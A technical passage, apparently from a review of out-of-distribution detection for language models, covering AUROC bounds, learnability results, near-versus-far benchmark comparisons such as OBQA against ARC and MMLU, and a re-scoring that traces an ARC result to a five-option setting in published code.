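Human judgements of similarity also predict the difficulty of detection imperfectly. Baran and colleagues shuffled the words of their ID headlines. A person would notice this at once, but the best of eight detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.68 on the shuffled headlines, compared with 0.80 on the held-out news categories and 0.93 on the tweets. Most of what these detectors respond to had apparently survived the shuffling.

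### A ceiling on AUROC

Overlap between two sets of questions limits how well any detector can separate them. One measure of overlap is the total variation distance, d, between the distributions of a detector's scores on ID and OOD questions. It is the largest difference, over all possible collections of scores, between the share of OOD questions and the share of ID questions that score in that collection. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no scores in common.

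Suppose that a detector flags every question that scores above a threshold t. Its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of OOD questions it flags, and its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of ID questions it flags. "Scores above t" is one of the collections that d covers, so the two rates can differ by at most d. As *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) sets out for detectors of AI-generated images, it follows that

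TPR ≤ min(FPR + d, 1)

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. Write u for FPR. The limit on TPR rises from d to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1 − d, and then it stays at 1. The area under it is

∫₀^{1−d} (u + d) du + ∫_{1−d}^{1} 1 du = (1 − d²)/2 + d

and therefore

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

The ceiling is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595 for d = 0.1 and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875 for d = 0.5.

AUROC reaches the ceiling when, for example, 10% of OOD questions score higher than every ID question, 10% of ID questions score lower than every OOD question, and the remaining 90% of each group follow the same distribution. If we draw one question at random from each group, both come from the shared distribution 81% of the time, and each is then equally likely to score higher. The OOD question scores higher in all other pairs, so AUROC is 1 − 0.81/2 = 0.595.

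*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but in general the formula is only an upper limit. For example, a detector might give a high score to 75% of OOD questions and 25% of ID questions, and a low score to the rest. Here d is 0.5, but AUROC is 0.75, below the limit of 0.875. If the two scores are the only information available, no other way of ordering them gives a higher AUROC.

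The formula also gives a minimum d for any AUROC. An AUROC of A requires d to be at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)), so an AUROC of 0.9 implies a d of at least 0.55. We can infer much less from a low AUROC. If every ID question scored 0.5 and the OOD questions were split evenly between scores of 0.1 and 0.9, AUROC would be 0.5 even though the two groups had no scores in common. A chance-level AUROC can therefore mean that the scores overlap or that they differ but can't be separated by a single threshold.

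### What a score can lose

The ceiling depends on the detector's scores, which may overlap far more than the questions themselves. A detector computes its score from the question, so any collection of scores corresponds to a collection of questions, namely those that receive one of these scores. The difference between the ID and OOD shares is the same for both collections. It follows that

d(scores) ≤ d(questions)

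This is the data-processing inequality for total variation. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) uses the corresponding result for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The inequality applies at every step inside a language model, so the hidden state can't separate two sets better than the text, the answer-letter probabilities can't separate them better than the hidden state, and the maximum probability can't separate them better than the full list of letter probabilities.

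Winkens and colleagues give a toy example of such a loss. Points belong to one of two classes according to their first coordinate, and OOD points differ only in their second. A network trained only to tell the classes apart can do so without keeping the second coordinate, and a detector using its internal features scored an AUROC of 0.67. The researchers then added contrastive training, which pushes the features of different inputs apart even within a class. The features then kept both coordinates, and AUROC rose to 1.00.

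The softmax function discards information as well. De la Jara and colleagues divide a set of logits into its "level", which is the largest logit, and its "sharpness", which is how far the largest exceeds the average. In the spoon question, with logits of 2, 4, 1 and 1, the level is 4 and the sharpness is 2. Subtracting 10 from every logit lowers the level to −6 but leaves each probability unchanged, because the same factor cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. A detector that uses only the probabilities of the four letters can't detect the drop.

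In their image experiments, this loss could be large. They compared detectors by FPR95, the share of OOD images that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. With a collection of bird species as the ID set, a softmax-based detector had an FPR95 of 23%, and one that used the largest logit had an FPR95 of 2%. This doesn't show that the level would help with science questions, but a researcher who saves the logits can test whether it does.

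In a text experiment by Baran and colleagues, the score matters more than the pair of datasets. They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative IMDB film reviews, then used Yelp reviews as the OOD set.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | Hidden state and logits | 0.984 |
| Nearest neighbours | Hidden state | 0.975 |
| Maximum probability | Output probabilities | 0.760 |
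| KL-matching | Output probabilities | 0.320 |

An AUROC of 0.984 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.82 between ViM's scores for the two kinds of review. By the data-processing inequality, the distributions of the reviews must be at least that far apart, so overlap between them can't explain why maximum probability has an AUROC of only 0.76. The classifier can assign about as high a probability to the positive label for a restaurant review as for a film review, even though the two are easy to tell apart by subject.

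The same could happen with OBQA and ARC. Crowd workers and exam writers may phrase questions differently enough for a detector to separate the two datasets by wording, while a language model answers both with nearly the same confidence. ARC would then be far for a detector that uses wording and near for one that uses the model's maximum probability, so calling ARC "near" is incomplete without naming the detector.

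A detector that reads only the question cannot detect concept shift, in which the correct outputs change but the inputs stay the same. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, applies the inequality to this case. The total variation between the old and new inputs is 0, so no score computed from them can beat chance. In the earlier example about the freezing point of water, only the answer key could reveal the change.

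Combining scores over many inputs can help greatly when the inputs change, but it doesn't help when only the labels change. Sanderink combined scores over 10,000 images and got an AUROC of 0.955 for detecting corrupted images, but exactly 0.500, which is chance level, when only the labels had changed.

A weak detector that flags 55% of OOD questions and 45% of ID questions has an AUROC of 0.55 for single questions. If the questions arrive in independent batches of 100, each from one source, the number of flags in a batch gives an AUROC of about 0.92. The ceiling on detection is at least as high for batches as for single questions, because ID and OOD batches differ more. A dataset that is near for decisions about single questions may therefore be easy to detect over a day of use.

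### When detection is learnable

The ceiling is the best a detector could do with full knowledge of both distributions, but a researcher usually has only ID examples for training. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when those examples are enough. Their classifier must assign ID inputs to the correct class and mark OOD inputs as OOD. They call detection "learnable" if one training method works for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, getting as close as desired to the best available classifier as the ID sample grows.

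They show that this requires a linear condition. Let α be the share of OOD inputs in the test, R_in the average loss on ID inputs and R_out the average loss on OOD inputs. For every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

min [(1 − α) R_in + α R_out] = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

Each minimum is over all available classifiers (strictly, it is an infimum, which a classifier may approach without reaching). Under this condition, doing well on ID inputs never requires doing worse on OOD inputs.

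The condition fails when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Suppose one question makes up 10% of each distribution, and all the others are easy to separate. Accepting the shared question as ID produces no ID errors, and flagging it as OOD produces no OOD errors, so both terms on the right can be 0. But one classifier can't do both. If 30% of test questions are OOD, accepting the shared question causes errors on 3% of the test, and flagging it causes errors on 7%. If 80% are OOD, flagging is the better choice. ID training data contain no information about the share of test questions that are OOD, so no training method can reliably choose correctly.

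Fang and colleagues prove that detection is unlearnable whenever such an overlap exists and the available classifiers include some with no ID loss and some with no OOD loss. Therefore, no method works for all possible distributions.

Learnability is a demanding standard, so a detector can still be useful when detection is "unlearnable". In the example, the two distributions differ by a total variation of 0.9, so the AUROC ceiling is 0.995. OBQA and ARC plausibly overlap a little, since either could have included a question about which material conducts heat. That overlap alone would make detection unlearnable under these conditions, but it wouldn't explain an AUROC close to 0.5.

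Removing the overlap doesn't always make detection learnable, because OOD inputs might lie anywhere outside the ID data. For fully connected neural networks of a suitable size, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping distributions exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. (They assume that confusing two ID classes never incurs a greater loss than flagging an ID input as OOD.) Prompts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary form a finite set, but it is so large that the result offers little practical reassurance.

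*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) also proves that, with only one in-distribution class and finitely many inputs, detection is learnable only if the available classifiers include nearly every possible function. Fang and colleagues take this to mean that a detector needs a large model.

Researchers usually have a limited number of ID datasets, which makes the condition more manageable. If the inputs are also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each ID distribution, a single classifier can come arbitrarily close to the lowest loss both on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution under consideration.

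The theory is most encouraging for far-OOD, which Fang and colleagues define as the case where every possible OOD input lies more than some distance τ from every possible ID input. Under suitable conditions, measuring an input's distance to the nearest training examples then detects OOD inputs in the limit. They leave near-OOD as an open question, since some near sets overlap with the ID data and others may not.

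*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one sample size must suffice for all the cases under consideration, from non-uniform learnability, where the required size can vary. Several of the earlier negative results become positive under the non-uniform version.

Multiple-choice questions also fit the theory imperfectly. The theory assumes that OOD inputs belong to classes absent from training, but ARC uses the same answer letters as OBQA. The argument about overlap still applies because it concerns only the inputs.

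### Rankings that change with the reference domain

Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors. De la Jara and colleagues found this in practice when they tested seven detectors on models that match images with text. Across 17 ID datasets, the detectors' ranking repeatedly reversed as the ID dataset changed. Some of their comparisons changed the ID data but kept the same OOD reference, so changes in the OOD images can't explain all the reversals.

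Every detector had an FPR95 of 89% or higher on at least one ID dataset. Replacing only the underlying model changed which detector performed best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

The detector NegLabel compares each image with words from the dictionary database WordNet that fall outside the ID classes. On ImageNet, its FPR95 was 13.1 percentage points better than that of a softmax score, but on handwritten digits it was 38.4 points worse. NegLabel selected nearly the same words for both datasets, and they suited ordinary photographs much better than digits.

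Increasing the number of ImageNet classes also made the largest logit fall further behind the softmax score. Changing the label set can therefore change which detector looks better, even if the test images stay the same.

Baran and colleagues' results suggest that text detectors behave similarly. With IMDB as the OOD set and Yelp as the reference, ViM beat nearest neighbours by 0.886 to 0.847. Nearest neighbours led by 0.872 to 0.839 when the reference was short film-review sentences from SST-2, although that gap is about as large as ViM's variation between training runs. SST-2 texts average about 10 words and IMDB reviews about 231, so length may explain part of the change. OBQA's short questions with lettered options differ from all of these references, so a detector's rank on images or reviews is weak evidence of its rank on OBQA.

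## Comparisons of near and far question sets

A researcher can compare near and far question sets by keeping the model and the detector fixed and changing only the test questions. Several studies tune a model on OpenBookQA (OBQA) and test it on ARC, which they call a smaller shift, and on MMLU subjects, which they call a larger one. These descriptions are based on how similar the test questions seem to those in OBQA.

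### The smaller-shift and larger-shift design

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, used this design to test a remedy for overconfidence. They tuned Llama2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ alone and adds a small trainable correction:

h = W₀a + BAa

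Here a is the input to a layer, h is the output, and A and B are the trained matrices. A reduces the input from 4,096 numbers to eight, and B expands those eight back to full size, so training adjusts only about six million numbers. The Laplace-LoRA method treats the trained values as the centre of a normal distribution, which is wider in directions that the training data constrain less. Averaging the model's answer probabilities over this distribution usually makes them less extreme.

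After tuning the model on OBQA, they tested it on ARC and four groups of MMLU subjects. They removed the few ARC questions with three or five options, but an option-count setting in their published code affected later work, as the next section describes.

They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence (the probability of the chosen answer) and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

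ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, acc_m is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_m is the bin's mean confidence. The table gives results after 5,000 training steps. All columns except the last are for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test set | Label | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence | ECE with Laplace-LoRA |
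|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | ID | 78.7% | 16.1% | 94.8% | 6.4% |
| ARC-Easy | Smaller shift | 77.7% | 15.8% | 93.5% | 6.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Smaller shift | 67.9% | 22.2% | 90.1% | 8.8% |
| MMLU health | Larger shift | 48.3% | 34.2% | 82.5% | 17.9% |
| MMLU computer science | Larger shift | 42.0% | 34.2% | 76.2% | 15.8% |
| MMLU engineering | Larger shift | 41.2% | 38.4% | 79.6% | 25.5% |
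| MMLU law | Larger shift | 37.4% | 35.2% | 72.6% | 24.7% |

The confidence column is calculated from the other figures. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, because positive and negative gaps can offset each other in an overall mean but not in the ECE. It reaches its maximum, accuracy plus ECE, if the model is overconfident in every bin.

If Llama2-7B was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell by only about one point from OBQA to ARC-Easy, but by 12 to 22 points from OBQA to the MMLU subjects. Maximum probability would then give a detector a weak signal for distinguishing ARC-Easy from OBQA and a stronger one for MMLU. This is only a rough guide, since AUROC depends on the whole distribution of confidence, not just its mean.

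The model tuned on OBQA was about 11 points less accurate on ARC-Challenge than on OBQA, and most of this drop seems to come from harder questions rather than from the change of dataset. When Yang and colleagues tuned a separate model on ARC-Challenge for the same number of steps, it scored 66.3% on that set, slightly less than the 67.9% of the model tuned on OBQA. However, ARC-Challenge has only about 1,100 training questions, and a larger training set might have given its own model an advantage. On ARC-Easy, tuning on the set itself did help, with an accuracy of 84.7% compared with 77.7% for the model tuned on OBQA.

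They tuned no models on MMLU subjects. Low accuracy on law could therefore come from difficulty, unfamiliarity or both.

Calibration also depends on when training stops. Yang and colleagues tuned a second model on 80% of the OBQA training questions and kept the version that did best on the remaining 20%. Its accuracy was within about three points of the first model's on every set, but its ECE was much lower, at 9.8% on OBQA and 28.4% on law.

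### Later versions of the same test

In *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used undergraduate chemistry and physics questions from MMLU for the larger shift. These are their results for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Test set | Accuracy after tuning on OBQA | ECE after tuning on OBQA | Accuracy after tuning on the test set's own training questions |
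|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA | 92.3% | 6.4% | 92.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 95.6% | 3.5% | 95.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 7.7% | 89.5% |
| MMLU chemistry | 53.0% | 23.3% | Not tested |
| MMLU physics | 53.0% | 23.2% | Not tested |

For this model, the smaller shift did not measurably reduce accuracy. The model tuned on OBQA did as well on both parts of ARC as models tuned on ARC, and it was better calibrated on ARC-Challenge than the model tuned on that set, with an ECE of 7.7% compared with 10.1%. It also scored higher on ARC-Easy than on OBQA, its reference set.

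The bound on mean confidence is about 99% for OBQA and for both parts of ARC, and about 76% for chemistry and physics. A detector that used only this model's confidence could easily fail on ARC, because the model answers ARC questions well and with high confidence.

ScalaBL, the method the paper proposes, learns a distribution over only about 1,000 extra parameters. It lowered expected calibration error to about 17% on chemistry and 16% on physics, still roughly seven times the 2.4% on OpenBookQA.

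Each MMLU set has about 100 questions, so an accuracy of 53% has a standard error of about five points. Samplawski and colleagues report a variation of one or two points between training runs, but this doesn't include the sampling error, because every run answered the same questions. The drop in accuracy from OBQA to the MMLU sets is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but a difference of a few points between chemistry and physics could be.

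"Larger shift" also means something different here. OBQA covers elementary school science, so moving to university chemistry and physics mainly changes the level. Moving to law, as Yang and colleagues did, also changes the subject.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also tests Llama2-7B on the seven test sets in the first table. Its baseline scores 77.7% on both OBQA and ARC-Easy, and between 37.4% and 48.3% on the MMLU subjects. However, the baseline row appears to combine results from two models, because its OBQA result matches Yang and colleagues' second model and its other results match their first.

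The combination hardly affects the accuracy comparison, since each of Yang and colleagues' models scored one point lower on ARC-Easy than on OBQA. But it distorts the calibration comparison. Each model's ECE was slightly lower on ARC-Easy than on OBQA (15.8% against 16.1%, and 8.6% against 9.8%), whereas in the combined row ECE rises from 9.8% on OBQA to 15.8% on ARC-Easy, which makes even a small shift appear to harm calibration.

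Lin and colleagues' method learns a distribution over the LoRA matrices during training. Its accuracy was 81.6% on OBQA, 78.9% on ARC-Easy and 69.5% on ARC-Challenge, with ECEs between 5% and 8%. On the MMLU subjects, its accuracy was 37.5% to 50.6% and its ECE 11% to 20%. Better calibration methods have narrowed the gap between ARC and MMLU in absolute terms, but all three studies still find a gap.

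### Detecting science, medicine and law questions

*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, used a similar design to test whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar questions, which accuracy and calibration don't directly measure. Li tuned IBM's Granite-3.1 3B Instruct on OBQA and used 500 questions from each of four out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. The small shifts were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and the large ones were medicine from MedMCQA and professional law from MMLU.

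Granite is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router scores 40 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores. Li replaced the fixed scores in some layers with probability distributions. The full-covariance variational router (FCVR), which had the best calibration and detection of Li's versions, uses a joint normal distribution over all 40 scores. The total variance of this distribution can serve as an OOD score.

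The table gives AUROCs for this variance and two kinds of entropy. Output entropy covers the model's whole vocabulary, so its maximum doesn't depend on the number of answer options.

| Router and detector | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, output entropy | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| FCVR, output entropy | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |
| Standard, entropy of expert selection | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
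| FCVR, variance of expert scores | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |

Every detector in the table did worst on ARC-Easy and better on medicine and law than on either part of ARC. The FCVR raised the AUROC of output entropy by 0.09 on medicine and 0.06 on law, but by 0.002 on ARC-Easy. With 500 questions on each side, an AUROC near 0.61 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the gain on ARC-Easy is indistinguishable from zero, while the gains on medicine and law are clear. A study's conclusion about the FCVR would therefore depend on which of these question sets it tested.

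The FCVR cut ECE on OBQA from 25.2% to 1.5% with almost no change in accuracy, but this better calibration did not help on ARC-Easy.

Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the order of the four sets. Harder questions tend to produce higher entropy, and medicine fits that pattern. When Li tuned Granite directly on medicine, it answered 55% of those questions correctly, compared with 74.6% for OBQA. But Granite scored 88.2% on ARC-Challenge after tuning on that set. By that measure ARC-Challenge is easier than OBQA, yet the OBQA-tuned model's entropy still tended to be higher on ARC-Challenge. Some of the signal may therefore reflect unfamiliarity. The accuracy of the OBQA-tuned model on all four sets would help to separate the two explanations.

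### Measuring distance inside a medical model

In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama2-7B with LoRA on medical questions from MedMCQA, rather than on elementary science, and tested detectors on MMLU subjects. They counted the medical subjects and college biology as near, and subjects such as law and computer science as far. All the questions have four options.

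The table gives AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance measured in two places. The first is the last layer's output, averaged over the question's tokens. The second is the LoRA adapter's internal values, which are the 16 numbers that matrix A produces in each LoRA module, averaged over tokens and concatenated across all layers.

| Detector | Clinical knowledge (near) | Anatomy (near) | College biology (near) | Computer science (far) | Professional law (far) |
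|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.651 | 0.383 | 0.654 | 0.587 | 0.712 |
| Last layer, Mahalanobis | 0.428 | 0.312 | 0.774 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Last layer, relative Mahalanobis | 0.688 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Adapter, Mahalanobis | 0.814 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Adapter, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.762 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.999 |

All the distance-based detectors were almost perfect on the far sets, computer science and law, so those sets can't be used to tell which detector is better. Their scores differ clearly on the near sets. On anatomy, a near set, computing ordinary Mahalanobis distance at the adapter instead of the last layer raised its AUROC from 0.312 to 0.733, while on law the same change lowered it slightly, from 0.999 to 0.994.

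An AUROC of 0.312 is well below chance, meaning that anatomy questions from MMLU tended to lie closer to the average MedMCQA question than MedMCQA's own test questions did. One possible explanation is that MedMCQA's questions, which come from many medical subjects, spread widely around their mean, while questions from one subject sit closer to it.

A simple example gives a similar value. If a single feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both groups, but a standard deviation of 1 for ID questions and 0.5 for OOD questions, the probability that a random OOD question lies farther from the mean than a random ID question is (2/π) arctan(0.5), or about 0.30. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.70, but in Salimbeni and colleagues' experiment it would also ruin the detection of law questions.

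#### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed relative Mahalanobis distance in 2021 to improve near-OOD detection. It subtracts a question's distance from a broader background set from its distance from the ID data:

RMD(z) = MD_ID(z) − MD_background(z)

Here z is the vector that represents the question, and MD is the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier, with a separate mean and covariance for each set. Salimbeni and colleagues used PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical abstracts, as the background.

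The subtraction removes differences that contribute equally to both distances. Suppose each question has two features, the ID mean is (0, 0), the background mean is (0, 4), and both covariance matrices are the identity. An ID question at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from the ID mean, while an OOD question at (1, 1) has a squared distance of only 2. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance therefore wrongly ranks the ID question as further out of distribution than the OOD question.

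The two questions have distances of 25 and 10 from the background mean. Their relative distances are 9 − 25 = −16 and 2 − 10 = −8, so the OOD question now scores higher. For each question, the first feature contributes the same amount to both distances and cancels, leaving only the second feature, along which the two means differ.

If the ID and background data both follow normal distributions, relative distance equals twice the logarithm of the ratio of background density to ID density, plus a constant. It measures how much better a question fits the background than the ID data, whereas ordinary distance measures only how unusual the question is among the ID data. This helps on near sets because a question from a related subject may be typical of the ID data in most respects.

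With last-layer values, relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.312 to 0.730 on anatomy and from 0.774 to 0.998 on college biology. With adapter values, it added only 0.03 on anatomy. A likely reason is that the adapter's matrices, learned from medical questions, already leave out much of the irrelevant variation.

The background set also gives the detector extra information about where OOD questions may lie. Salimbeni and colleagues acknowledge that near-OOD performance depends heavily on choosing a good background set. PubMedQA was a reasonable choice for questions near medicine, but it might help less with questions about veterinary law.

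The adapter values come from every layer, while the other values come from only the last, so some of the improvement could come from the earlier layers rather than the adapter. Measuring the full hidden state at every layer would help separate the two causes.

#### Detecting a new subject and detecting a wrong answer

The same study tested whether these distances could identify wrong answers. On the far subjects, Mahalanobis distance on the adapter had an AUROC of 0.509 for separating wrong answers from right ones, and output entropy had 0.547. Adding entropy to the rescaled distance gave 0.543 on the far subjects, 0.576 on the near subjects and 0.589 on MedMCQA.

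The distance distinguished law from medicine almost perfectly but hardly helped to predict which answers were wrong. A far set can be easy to detect even if the detector's scores are almost useless for judging individual answers within it.

### How text classification compares

Text classifiers also tend to detect large changes more easily than small ones, but a change of source often makes detection easier. In Baran and colleagues' news experiment, classifiers detected tweets on similar topics more easily than held-out categories from the same news collection.

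By analogy, ARC should be fairly easy to distinguish from OBQA because it comes from a different source. Li's AUROC on ARC-Easy may be only 0.61 because the detector used output entropy, which measures uncertainty about the answer. A detector that used the hidden state might do better, but the anatomy result shows that this isn't guaranteed. The layer and distance used can matter as much as whether the detector uses the hidden state or the output.

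### Carrying a confidence threshold to another set

Researchers often choose a confidence threshold on one question set and apply it to another. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied whether such thresholds keep the error rate within a limit, such as 10%. Their main score is −ln p, where p is the probability of the model's chosen option, and the model answers only when the score is at or below the threshold. They pick the highest threshold for which an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered questions stays within the limit.

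This procedure assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as those used to choose the threshold. When the researchers changed the proportions of different question groups, a single overall threshold broke the limit for at least one group in up to 47% of trials. Changing the mix of easy and hard questions can have this effect even if every question comes from a familiar dataset.

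The proposed solution sets a separate threshold for each combination of domain and difficulty. On ARC-Challenge, two of the three models tested had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Grouping by domain alone brought violations back to 11%, the same rate as with the single threshold. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, one of the two models answered no questions.

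Salem and colleagues also include a "domain shift" test, which applies a threshold set on MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge. The format changes as well as the subjects, because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options and ARC questions nearly always have four.

Suppose a model's top option has a logit 3 higher than each alternative, and probabilities are normalized over the listed options. With four options, the top option has a probability of e³/(e³ + 3) = 0.87 and a score (negative log-probability) of 0.14. With ten, the probability is e³/(e³ + 9) = 0.69 and the score is 0.37. A threshold of 0.25 would accept the four-option answer and reject the ten-option answer, although the logit margin is the same. Random guessing is also right 25% of the time with four options and 10% with ten. The test therefore combines dataset, domain and task-format shift, and its result can't be attributed to the new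 domain alone.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) similarly mixes these changes. Its in-distribution tasks have two or four options. Its domain-shift sets are MMLU, with four options; a collection of financial tweets, with 20 topics; and Banking77, a collection of banking requests, with 77 intents. The paper tests changes to the option list separately, for example by adding a near-duplicate of an existing option, but the number of options still varies widely within the domain-shift group.

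Their measure of distance from familiar data uses hidden states from the input text only, so changing the options doesn't affect it. They still leave this distance out of the score that predicts errors. Models were likely to make errors on inputs far from the reference data when these were requests with many possible intents, but not when they came from an easy set that included new classes. Models also gave confident wrong answers to knowledge questions that resembled familiar ones. Saeed and colleagues instead use distance to decide which group's threshold to apply.

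### Subject, difficulty, length and format

Two question sets may differ in several properties that affect AUROC, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of any one property. Adding more sets helps only if these properties vary separately. In Li's experiment, medicine and law both differ from OBQA in subject and in the level of knowledge they require, so their similar AUROCs don't show how much either property affected AUROC.

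Length is another possible cause. An OBQA question is usually a sentence or two, while professional-law questions often describe a case in a full paragraph. Length alone could affect hidden-state detectors, because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. Word count might also separate medicine from law quite well, so an AUROC of 0.999 is weak evidence that a detector responds to legal content.

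Question sets with the same number of options can also differ in format, as in McNamara's comparison of OBQA with MMLU mathematics. Matching the number of options removes an important difference, but the wording and layout can still vary.

ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison in these studies. They share a subject and a source, and differ mainly in the filter used to separate them. With the standard router, Li's AUROC for output entropy rose from 0.611 on ARC-Easy to 0.687 on ARC-Challenge, and then to 0.762 on medicine. The first increase is as large as the second, although it involves no comparable change of subject.

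## A re-scoring of published results: the effect of counting a fifth option

In the comparisons above, ARC was harder to tell apart from OBQA than medicine or law were. *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) reported an apparent exception. With a model tuned on OBQA, the AUROC for detecting ARC-Easy was 0.948, slightly higher than the 0.936 for MMLU mathematics. McNamara tried to reproduce these results and traced most of the ARC figure to the scoring code, which counted five answer options for questions that nearly always have four.

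### From logits to vacuity

The detector uses evidential deep learning (EDL), which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced for image classification in 2018. An ordinary classifier turns its logits into one set of probabilities, whereas an EDL model uses its logits to define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets. The narrower this distribution is, the closer the model comes to predicting a single set.

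For a question with K options, the calculation has five steps:

1. The model computes a logit zᵢ for each option's letter.
2. The softplus function turns each logit into evidence, which is never negative: eᵢ = ln(1 + exp(zᵢ)).
3. Adding 1 gives the Dirichlet parameter: αᵢ = eᵢ + 1.
4. The parameters add up to the total strength, S.
5. The expected probability of option i is αᵢ/S, and the vacuity is u = K/S.

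These are the values for the spoon question, with the same logits as before.

| Option | Logit | Evidence | α | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.13 | 3.13 | 0.24 |
| B | 4 | 4.02 | 5.02 | 0.39 |
| C | 1 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 0.18 |
| D | 1 | 1.31 | 2.31 | 0.18 |

S is 12.77, so the vacuity is 4/12.77 = 0.31. The 4 comes from step 3, which adds 1 for each option regardless of the evidence. Vacuity is therefore the share of S that doesn't come from evidence. It is 1 when there is no evidence, because S then equals K, and it approaches 0 as evidence grows, so researchers read it as a measure of ignorance and expect it to be higher for unfamiliar questions.

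Training minimizes

Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − αᵢ/S)² + αᵢ(S − αᵢ) / (S²(S + 1)) ] + λR

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the expected probability, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. R penalizes evidence for wrong options, and λ sets its weight. Nothing in the formula limits evidence for the correct option, and more of it always reduces the loss, so the model can become overconfident. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) lists this as one of two drawbacks of the standard method. The other is the 1 in step 3, which it describes as a heuristic choice.

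Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called IB-EDL, where IB stands for "information bottleneck". Their model predicts a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each logit, draws 20 random samples from the resulting normal distribution, and averages them before step 2. The penalty R gives way to a different one, proportional to

½ Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 2 ln σᵢ)

The μᵢ² term grows quickly as a logit moves away from 0, which discourages very large amounts of evidence.

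The method also takes little compute. According to MCML (2025), the Munich research centre where the team works, the usual way of checking a model's confidence requires several runs, whereas an EDL model needs only one. On OBQA, IB-EDL reduced Llama3-8B's expected calibration error to 2.3%, from 8.3% with standard EDL and 10.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, at about the same accuracy.

### The published detection results

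Li and colleagues then used the OBQA-tuned models as detectors. The table gives their mean AUROCs over three runs with Llama3-8B.

| Method and score | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, maximum probability | 0.581 | 0.631 | 0.644 | 0.914 |
| Standard EDL, vacuity | 0.748 | 0.790 | 0.776 | 0.929 |
| IB-EDL, maximum probability | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.892 | 0.936 |
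| IB-EDL, vacuity | 0.948 | 0.926 | 0.855 | 0.936 |

Vacuity with IB-EDL beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.37 on ARC-Easy but by 0.02 on mathematics. This could be because the method is much better at detecting small shifts, but mathematics was also the only one of the four sets that the code scored over four options, the same number as OBQA.

### Where the fifth option came from

McNamara fine-tuned Llama3-8B twice for each method, once with Li and colleagues' published code (Implementation A) and once with separately written code (Implementation B). Implementation A came close to the published IB-EDL results. Implementation B did not, although its accuracy and calibration on OBQA were similar. That discrepancy led McNamara to inspect the published data-loading code, which set the variable "n_labels" to 5 for both parts of ARC.

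With that setting, the code computed evidence for the letters A to E on every ARC question, although 99.81% of those questions had no option E. It still used four letters for the OBQA questions.

The setting appears to come from a configuration file in Yang and colleagues' code for Laplace-LoRA, the calibration method described in the previous section. It is also in the code for *C-LoRA* (2025), a later method that adapts its uncertainty estimate to each input. Someone who read only the papers would probably not have noticed it, because Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues all write that they used the logits for A, B, C and D.

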